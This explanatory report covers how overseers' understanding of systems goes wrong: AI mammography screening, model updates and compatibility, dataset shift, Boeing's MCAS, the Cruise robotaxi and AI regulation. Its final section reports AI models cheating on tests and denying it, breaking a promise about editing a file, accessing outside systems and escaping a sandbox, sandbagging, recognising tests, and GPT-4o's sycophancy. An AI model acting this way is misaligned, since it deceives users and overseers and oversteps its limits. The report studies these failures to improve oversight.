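Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. But that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that was not statistically significant, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them sooner may still have helped many of the women, since most of these cancers were small and invasive, but some might never have caused harm.

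The procedure made radiologists less dependent on their own sense of when the AI would be wrong. Its designers decided in advance which examinations needed a second reader. They also hid the marks at first so that radiologists could form an opinion of the image before seeing what the software had marked. Radiologists still used their own judgment, and recalled only 39% of the women in the software's highest-risk group.

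But the score itself was meant to influence them. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to be more alert when cancer was likely and less inclined to raise false alarms when it wasn't. This works if the scores are sound, but a woman whose cancer gets a low score has only one reader, who has been led to expect a healthy image. Chen's results show how that expectation could lead to a missed cancer. In the Swedish trial, any such misses did not outweigh the overall gains. Invasive lobular cancer is one type to watch because it can be hard to see on a mammogram. Screening found 31 cases of it in the AI group and 40 in the other, though the difference could be due to chance.

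The radiologists in the trial also got some feedback, because they saw the test results of women they had recalled. AI support had raised detection by 20% when Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women, and by 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more as they saw those test results. Radiologists could learn from them which of the software's warnings were right, but not which cancers it had missed in women nobody recalled.

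Agarwal and colleagues would divide the work more sharply. They calculate that the best policy usually gives a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction, because radiologists are so poor at combining that prediction with their own judgment. In the Swedish trial, radiologists read every examination and could see the AI's score, yet this procedure did better than reading by two radiologists. The two studies differ in their tools, tasks and measures of accuracy, so the trial doesn't refute the calculation, but it does show that people can work well with an AI's output under a suitable procedure.

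The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the delayed marks or the second readings. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that it also used a single AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists while they read the mammograms. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and the AI each assessed the mammograms, and any examination the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

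## AI systems that change after people have learned them

A radiologist may spend years learning which images an AI tool misreads. The tool's maker can then install a new version that misreads different images, which makes the radiologist's process model wrong even though it was correct for the old version.

Leveson calls this kind of problem asynchronous evolution, a term from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. One part of a system changes, but the parts that depend on it do not change to match. For example, the unit that sent the confusing error message on Ariane 5 ran software from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, which violated an assumption in that software, and the rocket broke up shortly after launch.

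People sometimes keep their old beliefs about a system after it has changed. In 1998 controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun, partly because nobody had told them about a change to the procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes. Leveson recommends that designers record the assumptions behind a safety analysis so that others can recheck them when something changes. Recording assumptions is harder for an overseer of an AI system, who has picked up many of them through use and may never have put them into words.

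An overseer's knowledge of an AI system can go out of date because the developer updates the system, because the cases it handles change, or because people start using it for work that nobody tested it on. An update usually comes with a version number and perhaps release notes, but these may leave out the most important change, as when Boeing kept a new flight-control function out of the 737 MAX's pilot manuals. Nobody announces a change in the cases, so the overseer has to notice that the system is behaving oddly. When people use the system for untested work, there may be no sign of a problem, because its output looks as confident as it does on familiar work.

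### How a more accurate version can cause more errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a compatibility score for updates. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 940:

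| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The compatibility score is 855/900, or 95%. A user who had learned the old error boundary perfectly would have checked the 100 cases the old version got wrong, accepted the other 900 and let no errors through. If they do the same after the update, they will catch 15 errors and miss 45, even though the system has become more accurate. If the update had fixed 40 old errors and added no new ones, the system's accuracy would also be 94%, but the user would still miss no errors.

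If the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's, it would still get about 94% of those 900 cases right. A score of 95% is only slightly higher, so it needs to be compared with the new version's accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in their assembly-line game. Participants played 150 rounds, and after 75 of them Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some participants got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. Marvin might, for example, have gone from being wrong about blue squares to being wrong only about small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which did introduce new errors. Scores rose after the compatible update, but participants with the incompatible one did worse than if Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn when it made mistakes. Their scores eventually levelled off again. Clinicians would probably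 take much longer to adapt, because they learn outcomes late if at all.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained simple prediction programs on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000 and compared the two versions. Compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, even though the new versions all performed better. The first versions were weak and the jump in data was large, so a mature product might do better. Developers can also train for compatibility by adding a penalty:

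total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right).

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily in training. In their tests, raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but the loss grew as they pushed compatibility higher.

Developers also need to know the right answers to calculate the score. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that medicine has no universally agreed definition of sepsis or test for it, so developers of a sepsis tool may not be able to say which version was right. Clinicians face a similar difficulty when a tool gives one diagnosis for a patient and, after an update, a different one for another patient with the same symptoms and history. They can't tell whether the update made the tool better or worse on such cases, and may assume that the newer version is right. Human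 experts change their minds too, but Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague why.

### New versions of language models

Later studies of language models have mostly counted changed answers, without testing how people adapt to them. Counting these changes is also harder than it was with Marvin, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. If a model answers each question correctly four times out of five, two runs of the unchanged model would have a compatibility score of only 80%.

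In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to each of three OpenAI models 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the version labels, they found no reliable changes.

| Update | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
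|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

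Both updates made the model worse on some questions, even where the average score rose. The researchers chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so these percentages are probably higher than a user would see in everyday work.

Users who try a few familiar questions after an update will miss many of these declines. Xu and Wu picked one random answer from each model for every question and looked for right answers that had turned wrong. Across all their comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, this check found only 87 of the 202 reliable declines. It also produced 88 apparent declines on questions that had not reliably got worse.

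An update can also affect some users and not others. Sol's lower score for following instructions was almost entirely due to formatting, and the drop shrank to 0.04 points when the marking allowed for small differences in format. Someone reading the answers might not notice, but a program that requires an exact format could stop working.

Updates can also come quickly. Google released four versions of its Gemini Flash model, 3.5 to 3.8, between May and September 2026. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well such models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini Flash's regression rate fell with each release, reaching 2.3% in the update from 3.7 to 3.8. But that figure is for one wording of the task, and another wording led to much higher rates for nearly all the model families in the study.

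Users would benefit from a warning about which answers are most likely to have got worse after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that could provide this warning and found none that worked everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to an answer worked better, but this requires keeping the old version available.

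Users notice some changes on their own, as they did in 2025 when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Other changes may happen without a new version number. In a small manual test of Anthropic's Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and a version that failed a security-related test the next. The paper suggests that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. That is possible, but a single failure is weak evidence because the model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

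### When the patients change

An AI system can also become less reliable even if its software stays the same. This can happen when the cases it receives no longer resemble those its developers trained it on, a change researchers call dataset shift.

The arrival of COVID-19 changed the patients whom Epic's sepsis model was scoring. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients. The fall in patient numbers alone would have raised the share to about 14%, but the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

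At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off within four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. In this case, overseers heard about a problem and acted on it. But the study did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues note that even correct alerts might not have led to suitable care for patients with COVID-19, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections.

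The nurses noticed because the tool raised more alarms, but they would have had no such sign if it had begun to miss more cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 of the later patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model raised seven more false alarms and missed one more case of sepsis than it would have at its earlier level of performance.

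Changes in what doctors do can have the same effect. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicted deaths among patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. One hospital began ordering fewer of two common blood tests that the model used. Among patients with respiratory disease, the model then became 12 percentage points less likely to rank a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Yet when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the researchers found no shift. A doctor who knew about both changes would have struggled to guess which one mattered.

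Subasri and colleagues looked for shifts by comparing the model's predictions for patients from the most recent 14 days with its predictions for earlier patients. This method could warn a hospital early because it doesn't require waiting to find out who died. In old records, it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but none for the pandemic period as a whole. The researchers have shown that the method works on past data, but not that clinicians would respond well to its warnings.

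### When the use spreads

Leveson uses the pacemaker as an example of a device that people began to use in new ways. Engineers assumed that the patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while someone programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, so the original safety analysis no longer applied, even though the device had not changed.

An AI tool can have similar problems when it is used at another hospital. In the Toronto study, models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones. With general-purpose language models, the change to a new use is less obvious. A user who has had good results with summaries may move on to contracts and then to medical questions without any single step feeling like a new use.

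### What makers of medical AI tell users about changes

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get approval for specified changes in advance. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their impact.

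The plans are optional and can't extend a device beyond its intended use. They also cover only changes the maker intends, so they don't help a hospital notice when its patient population has changed.

The law largely lets the FDA decide what makers must tell users. According to the text on FindLaw, the agency "may require" labelling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as the plan intended. In a January 2025 webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, FDA officials recommended that the label state that the device has a plan. They said that after each change, the maker should add a description of what changed, the device's current performance and the data behind it. The maker should also explain how users will learn of changes, for instance through a version history.

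That information may not be enough to correct a doctor's process model. In one of the FDA's examples, the plan for an imaging system that highlights possible cancers lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, provided its rates of missed cancers and false alarms stay within set limits. Suppose the old version missed 10 cancers in every 100, all of them small, and the new version misses the same number, all of them near the edge of the image. The update would satisfy the plan, and the overall figures on the label would stay the same. But a doctor who had learned to look for small cancers that the software missed would now be looking for the wrong kind.

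Hatherley suggests giving users an "update card" after each change, with any changes to the error boundary listed on it. This doctor could learn from such a card where to look, if the maker had tested for the difference. Hatherley doubts that makers could keep the cards up to date for a tool that changes every other day, and warns that the cards might burden doctors who already have too much to read.

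## Regulators who depend on what companies report

The regulator that approved an imaging tool often depends, as doctors do, on the maker's records to learn how the tool has changed. A regulator is a controller of a company and its products. It can grant or suspend permits, attach conditions to them, order recalls and impose fines. To choose well among these actions, it needs an accurate process model of the product and of how the company runs it, but most of its feedback comes from the company.

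### From the engineer to the official

That feedback consists mainly of applications, safety analyses and test results before approval, and mainly of incident reports afterwards. Regulators also inspect and test, and hear from whistleblowers, journalists and the public. But these sources may cover only a small part of what the company knows, as the inspections of Shell's paperwork at Moerdijk did.

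An important fact has to pass through several people before it can inform a regulator's decision. Someone at the company must notice it, see that it matters and put it in a document that the regulator receives. Someone at the regulator must send it to the official who decides, and that official must understand it. If each of these five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the official would receive and understand about 59% of important facts (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

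*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, gives reasons why such facts get lost. Reporting is rarely anyone's main job, so people put it off when they are busy. People who report a problem may get the blame for it and keep quiet the next time. Controllers also tend to keep a view they have already formed unless the conflicting information is very hard to miss.

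### How MCAS grew

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it because the MAX's new engines sat further forward and tended to pitch the nose up when it was already high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

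MCAS was conventional software, so the FAA could in principle have known exactly what it would do. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how the design changed. MCAS originally worked only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

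The larger limit made the pilots' reaction time more important. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, describes an assumption that pilots would respond correctly to a mistaken activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should have been able to correct. It would reach the old limit of 0.6 degrees in about two seconds but keep moving for about nine to reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees, so a slow pilot would have much more to correct after the redesign.

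Boeing did not update all the documents that described MCAS. The certification plans and an early safety assessment left out its use at low speeds. In a presentation to the FAA after the first crash, Boeing acknowledged that its hazard table still gave the old limits. Boeing had analysed the effects of failures before the redesign and had not repeated the analysis.

AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that FAA flight-test staff knew the redesign had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told investigators that they did not. Boeing's managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

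The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing. It can authorise a company's employees to do certification work on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It initially kept control of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated their approval in the last few months before certification.

### What Boeing held back and what the FAA missed

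Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, and sometimes described it as new. But minutes of a 2013 meeting show that employees feared "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was new. They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. The description was technically accurate but gave officials less reason to examine MCAS closely.

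In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the result in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that it had told the FAA.

The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew of the redesign when he wrote to the FAA about the manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the redesign by around November 2016 and concealed it from the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

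The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that disconnected groups inside the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so nobody could easily understand its full significance. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers, the documents in which they settle unusual certification questions, but none was specifically about MCAS. The reviewers believed that FAA staff would probably have required one if they had known the details. An issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

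The FAA's beliefs about pilots were also doubtful. Its guidance allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react, but the reviewers found no studies to support those figures. The three-second assumption dated back decades, to a time when crews watched their autopilots more closely. Even with a complete account of MCAS, officials would therefore have expected pilots to respond faster than they do. Only Boeing had the simulator result that could have corrected that expectation. The FAA's certification engineers could, however, have learned of the redesign from their own colleagues.

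The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS even though both the agency and Boeing had followed the established process.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her. The taxi was also a controller with a flawed process model, which did not include the pedestrian underneath the vehicle.

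In early messages, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. This figure comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators. Staff had debated whether to show officials the whole 45-second video and decided to, partly to avoid accusations of "hiding the ball". They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer questions.

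| Agency | What happened with the video | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Connection problems, but Cruise sent a copy within hours | No |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Staff say they played it all; the DMV says it saw only part | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Played without problems | Yes, according to staff |
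| CPUC | Declined to watch it, according to staff | No |

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the video. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident and stressed the other driver's role. The law firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators, and a forensic check did not establish which video the DMV saw. But the firm's account also shows that the plan was a poor one, because officials who believed that the car had stopped had no reason to ask whether it had moved again.

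The missing fact, that the car drove off with the woman underneath, mattered more to regulators than who had caused the first collision. If the car had only hit a woman thrown in front of it and stopped, the fault might lie entirely with the other driver. But a car that drives off with someone underneath could do the same after any collision, whoever caused it. A regulator that knew only that the car had hit her and stopped would have had much less reason to take Cruise's cars off the road.

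The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. NHTSA had already opened an investigation, and Cruise recalled its cars in November. The CPUC fined the company $112,500 in June 2024, and in September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000.

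The false report is the clearest case of withholding. NHTSA required a written account within a day of the crash, and the one Cruise sent left out the dragging. A bad internet connection can't explain that omission, though it may explain why officials did not see the end of a video. NHTSA received the full video the same day, so anyone at the agency who watched to the end could have seen the dragging.

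### What new AI laws would tell regulators

Several new laws require developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to provide information about them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026.

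Each kind of feedback could correct some false beliefs and leave others in place:

| Feedback | A false belief it could correct | A false belief it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | The company has a plan for a certain risk | Staff follow the plan |
| Incident report | A certain kind of failure has never happened | Failures that nobody noticed did not happen |
| Whistleblower | The company has told the regulator everything important | A hazard that employees also underestimate is small |
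| Annual audit | The company's documents match its practice | A model released since the audit is equally safe |
| Regulator's own evaluation | The company's test results are reliable | Behaviour outside the tests is safe |

Companies file incident reports only after something has gone wrong, and the law defines which incidents count. SB 53, for example, covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. A simulator result like Boeing's would probably not have to be reported. The law also requires a public report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, so a company could have the same motive as Boeing to describe a large change as a small one.

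The number of reports can mislead as well. Suppose one company has 40 incidents in a year, notices 20 and reports 18. Another has 20 incidents, notices 19 and reports all 19. A regulator who sees only the reports may conclude that the second company is slightly more dangerous, although it had half as many incidents.

A shorter deadline gives regulators news sooner, but the company may not yet know what happened. Cruise had only a day to report its crash, but it already knew the most important fact and left it out, so a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days would not have helped. Protection for whistleblowers might have helped more, because any of the 100 or so employees who knew could have told the DMV. It would have been less useful at Boeing, because employees who accept that a design needs no change have nothing to report. An engineer there asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure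 of a single sensor, but colleagues who discussed a faulty sensor the following year decided that no redesign was necessary.

An auditor with access to the documents and the software could have found that Boeing's hazard table still gave the old limit for MCAS. But an auditor who checked only compliance might have found nothing wrong. After the first crash, the FAA's draft review of how it had certified MCAS identified no breaches of its rules, despite gaps in what Boeing had told it. In its covering letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that complying with every rule doesn't necessarily make a complex system safe. Annual audits may also be too infrequent for AI models that developers update several times a year.

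The regulator's own evaluations are the only feedback in the table that doesn't have to rely on what the company reports about itself. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. The Commission still has to know what to look for, and model tests can be unreliable. The results must also reach the officials who make the decisions. FAA staff saw the more powerful MCAS in flight tests, but their colleagues kept using the old description.

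### Regulators who knew and did not act

Some critics would say that regulators' main problem is a lack of power or will, and the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX is good evidence for this. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the aircraft could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

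The estimate of 15 crashes looks less damning given that it was based on 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about one crash a year for every 10,000 aircraft. Only about 400 were flying at the time, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. On those figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was 2% or 3%.

That small risk depended on the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. If the true figure had been 90, the risk would have been ten times as high. By December the FAA understood what MCAS did, but it was probably still wrong about how pilots would respond. Its head of aviation safety later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that revelations about MCAS, such as its reliance on one sensor, had not seriously concerned him, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to step in.

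False beliefs explain only part of what the FAA did. It was the last aviation authority to ground the aircraft after the second crash, although authorities elsewhere probably knew no more about MCAS. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced later FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They also reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the auditors' review of the crashes. Better reports from companies would do little to help a regulator that interferes with efforts to find out what went wrong.

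Regulators' power over companies also matters. The DMV could stop Cruise's driverless service with a single order, and doing so probably hurt the company more than all its fines. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's access to the market.

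Even a regulator that accepts its auditors' findings may be slow to act on them. In 2021 the FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The auditors still list two as open, including one to update the rule on how companies add new technology to old aircraft designs.

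## AI developers whose tests give a false picture

A developer that reports every test result honestly can still mislead a regulator if its tests gave it a false picture of the model. AI developers are controllers too, because they decide whether to release a model, what limits to put on it and when to withdraw it. Anthropic, for instance, offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Until a model is in wide use, developers have to base such decisions mostly on tests.

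### How a test can mislead

A test that counts only completed tasks can record cheating as skill. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave cybersecurity tasks to five frontier models, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

A test can also be accurate but miss the conditions of use, as at Moerdijk, where the catalyst had changed since the tests. Developers may even be wrong about the conditions inside their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the internet, and in four incidents Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. Anthropic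 found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth after discovering more transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Finally, a test can change the behaviour it measures. A learner driver takes more care with an examiner in the car, so a driving test is better evidence of how well the learner can drive than of how they will drive alone. An AI model that recognises a test may also act differently, and developers are finding this harder to deal with as models improve.

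### Six false beliefs about an AI model

Barrett and colleagues list six ways a human controller's process model of an AI system can fail. They wrote about systems already in operation, but tests before release could produce most of the false beliefs they list.

| Failure | The developer's false belief | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mis-specified objective | Training rewarded the behaviour we wanted | Observed in a released product |
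| Different learned goal | The AI model learned the goal we rewarded | Signs of it in experiments; a lasting goal of the model's own is hypothetical |
| Alignment shown only under test | Good behaviour in tests will continue in use | Changes in behaviour observed; a strategy to hide other goals is hypothetical |
| Capability underestimated | The AI model can't do more than it did in tests | Observed; deliberate underperformance is harder to establish |
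| Capability overestimated | The AI model can do what its scores suggest | Observed |
| Shift in conditions | Use will resemble training and testing | Observed |

The first two failures are easy to confuse. An objective is mis-specified when developers reward something other than what they want, and their tests don't reveal the difference. A different learned goal can arise even when the reward is correct, because the AI model may learn another goal that earns the same reward in training. For example, an agent that tries to fix bugs and one that tries to get high marks for fixing bugs will behave identically as long as only real fixes get high marks.

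Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment to tell such agents apart. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, describes how the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although it could finish its task only by editing that file.

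A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, before release, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If it had followed the leaders' wishes, it would have broken the promise more often in the second case. Although the researchers had planted these beliefs, the result is still a warning that ordinary training can hide what a model has learned to pursue. It doesn't show that o3 had a lasting goal of its own that it would have pursued after release.

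A case from July 2026 fits the fourth failure, underestimated capability. In an internal safety test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of its sandbox and into a production database at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It carried out more than 17,000 operations, and nobody detected them as they happened, 钛媒体 reports. OpenAI presumably expected the sandbox to contain the model, so it either underestimated the model or overestimated the sandbox.

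Barrett and colleagues also mention sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately underperforms on a test. Testers can't detect this from a low score alone, because a model that holds back gets the same score as one that can't do the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

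Test scores can also be too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that when the company tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 could find obscure information on the web, the model in some cases recognised the test and obtained its answers. Anyone who took the resulting score at face value would have overestimated the model's skill at searching.

Epic's sepsis model is an example of the last failure, because COVID-19 changed the patients it scored. An update to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a mis-specified objective, though a change in how people used ChatGPT also contributed to the problem.

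### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company came to release it.

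OpenAI trains such models partly by having them write responses, rating the responses and making highly rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them one at a time would not have exposed the problem.

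Before release, OpenAI had several kinds of feedback on the combined model:

| Feedback | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

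The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it was not fully independent of the training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, these ratings will push the model towards flattery in training and then make the flattery look like an improvement in the trial.

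The expert testers' evidence did not depend on users' approval, but their warning was vague. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

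That judgement benefits from hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often its testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, and a company that held back every update that made testers uneasy might release very little. But OpenAI's figures gave it little reason to dismiss the testers' unease about this update, because none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly after seeing how the model behaved in ordinary use. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had already reached the public, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the problem, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The post also said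 OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

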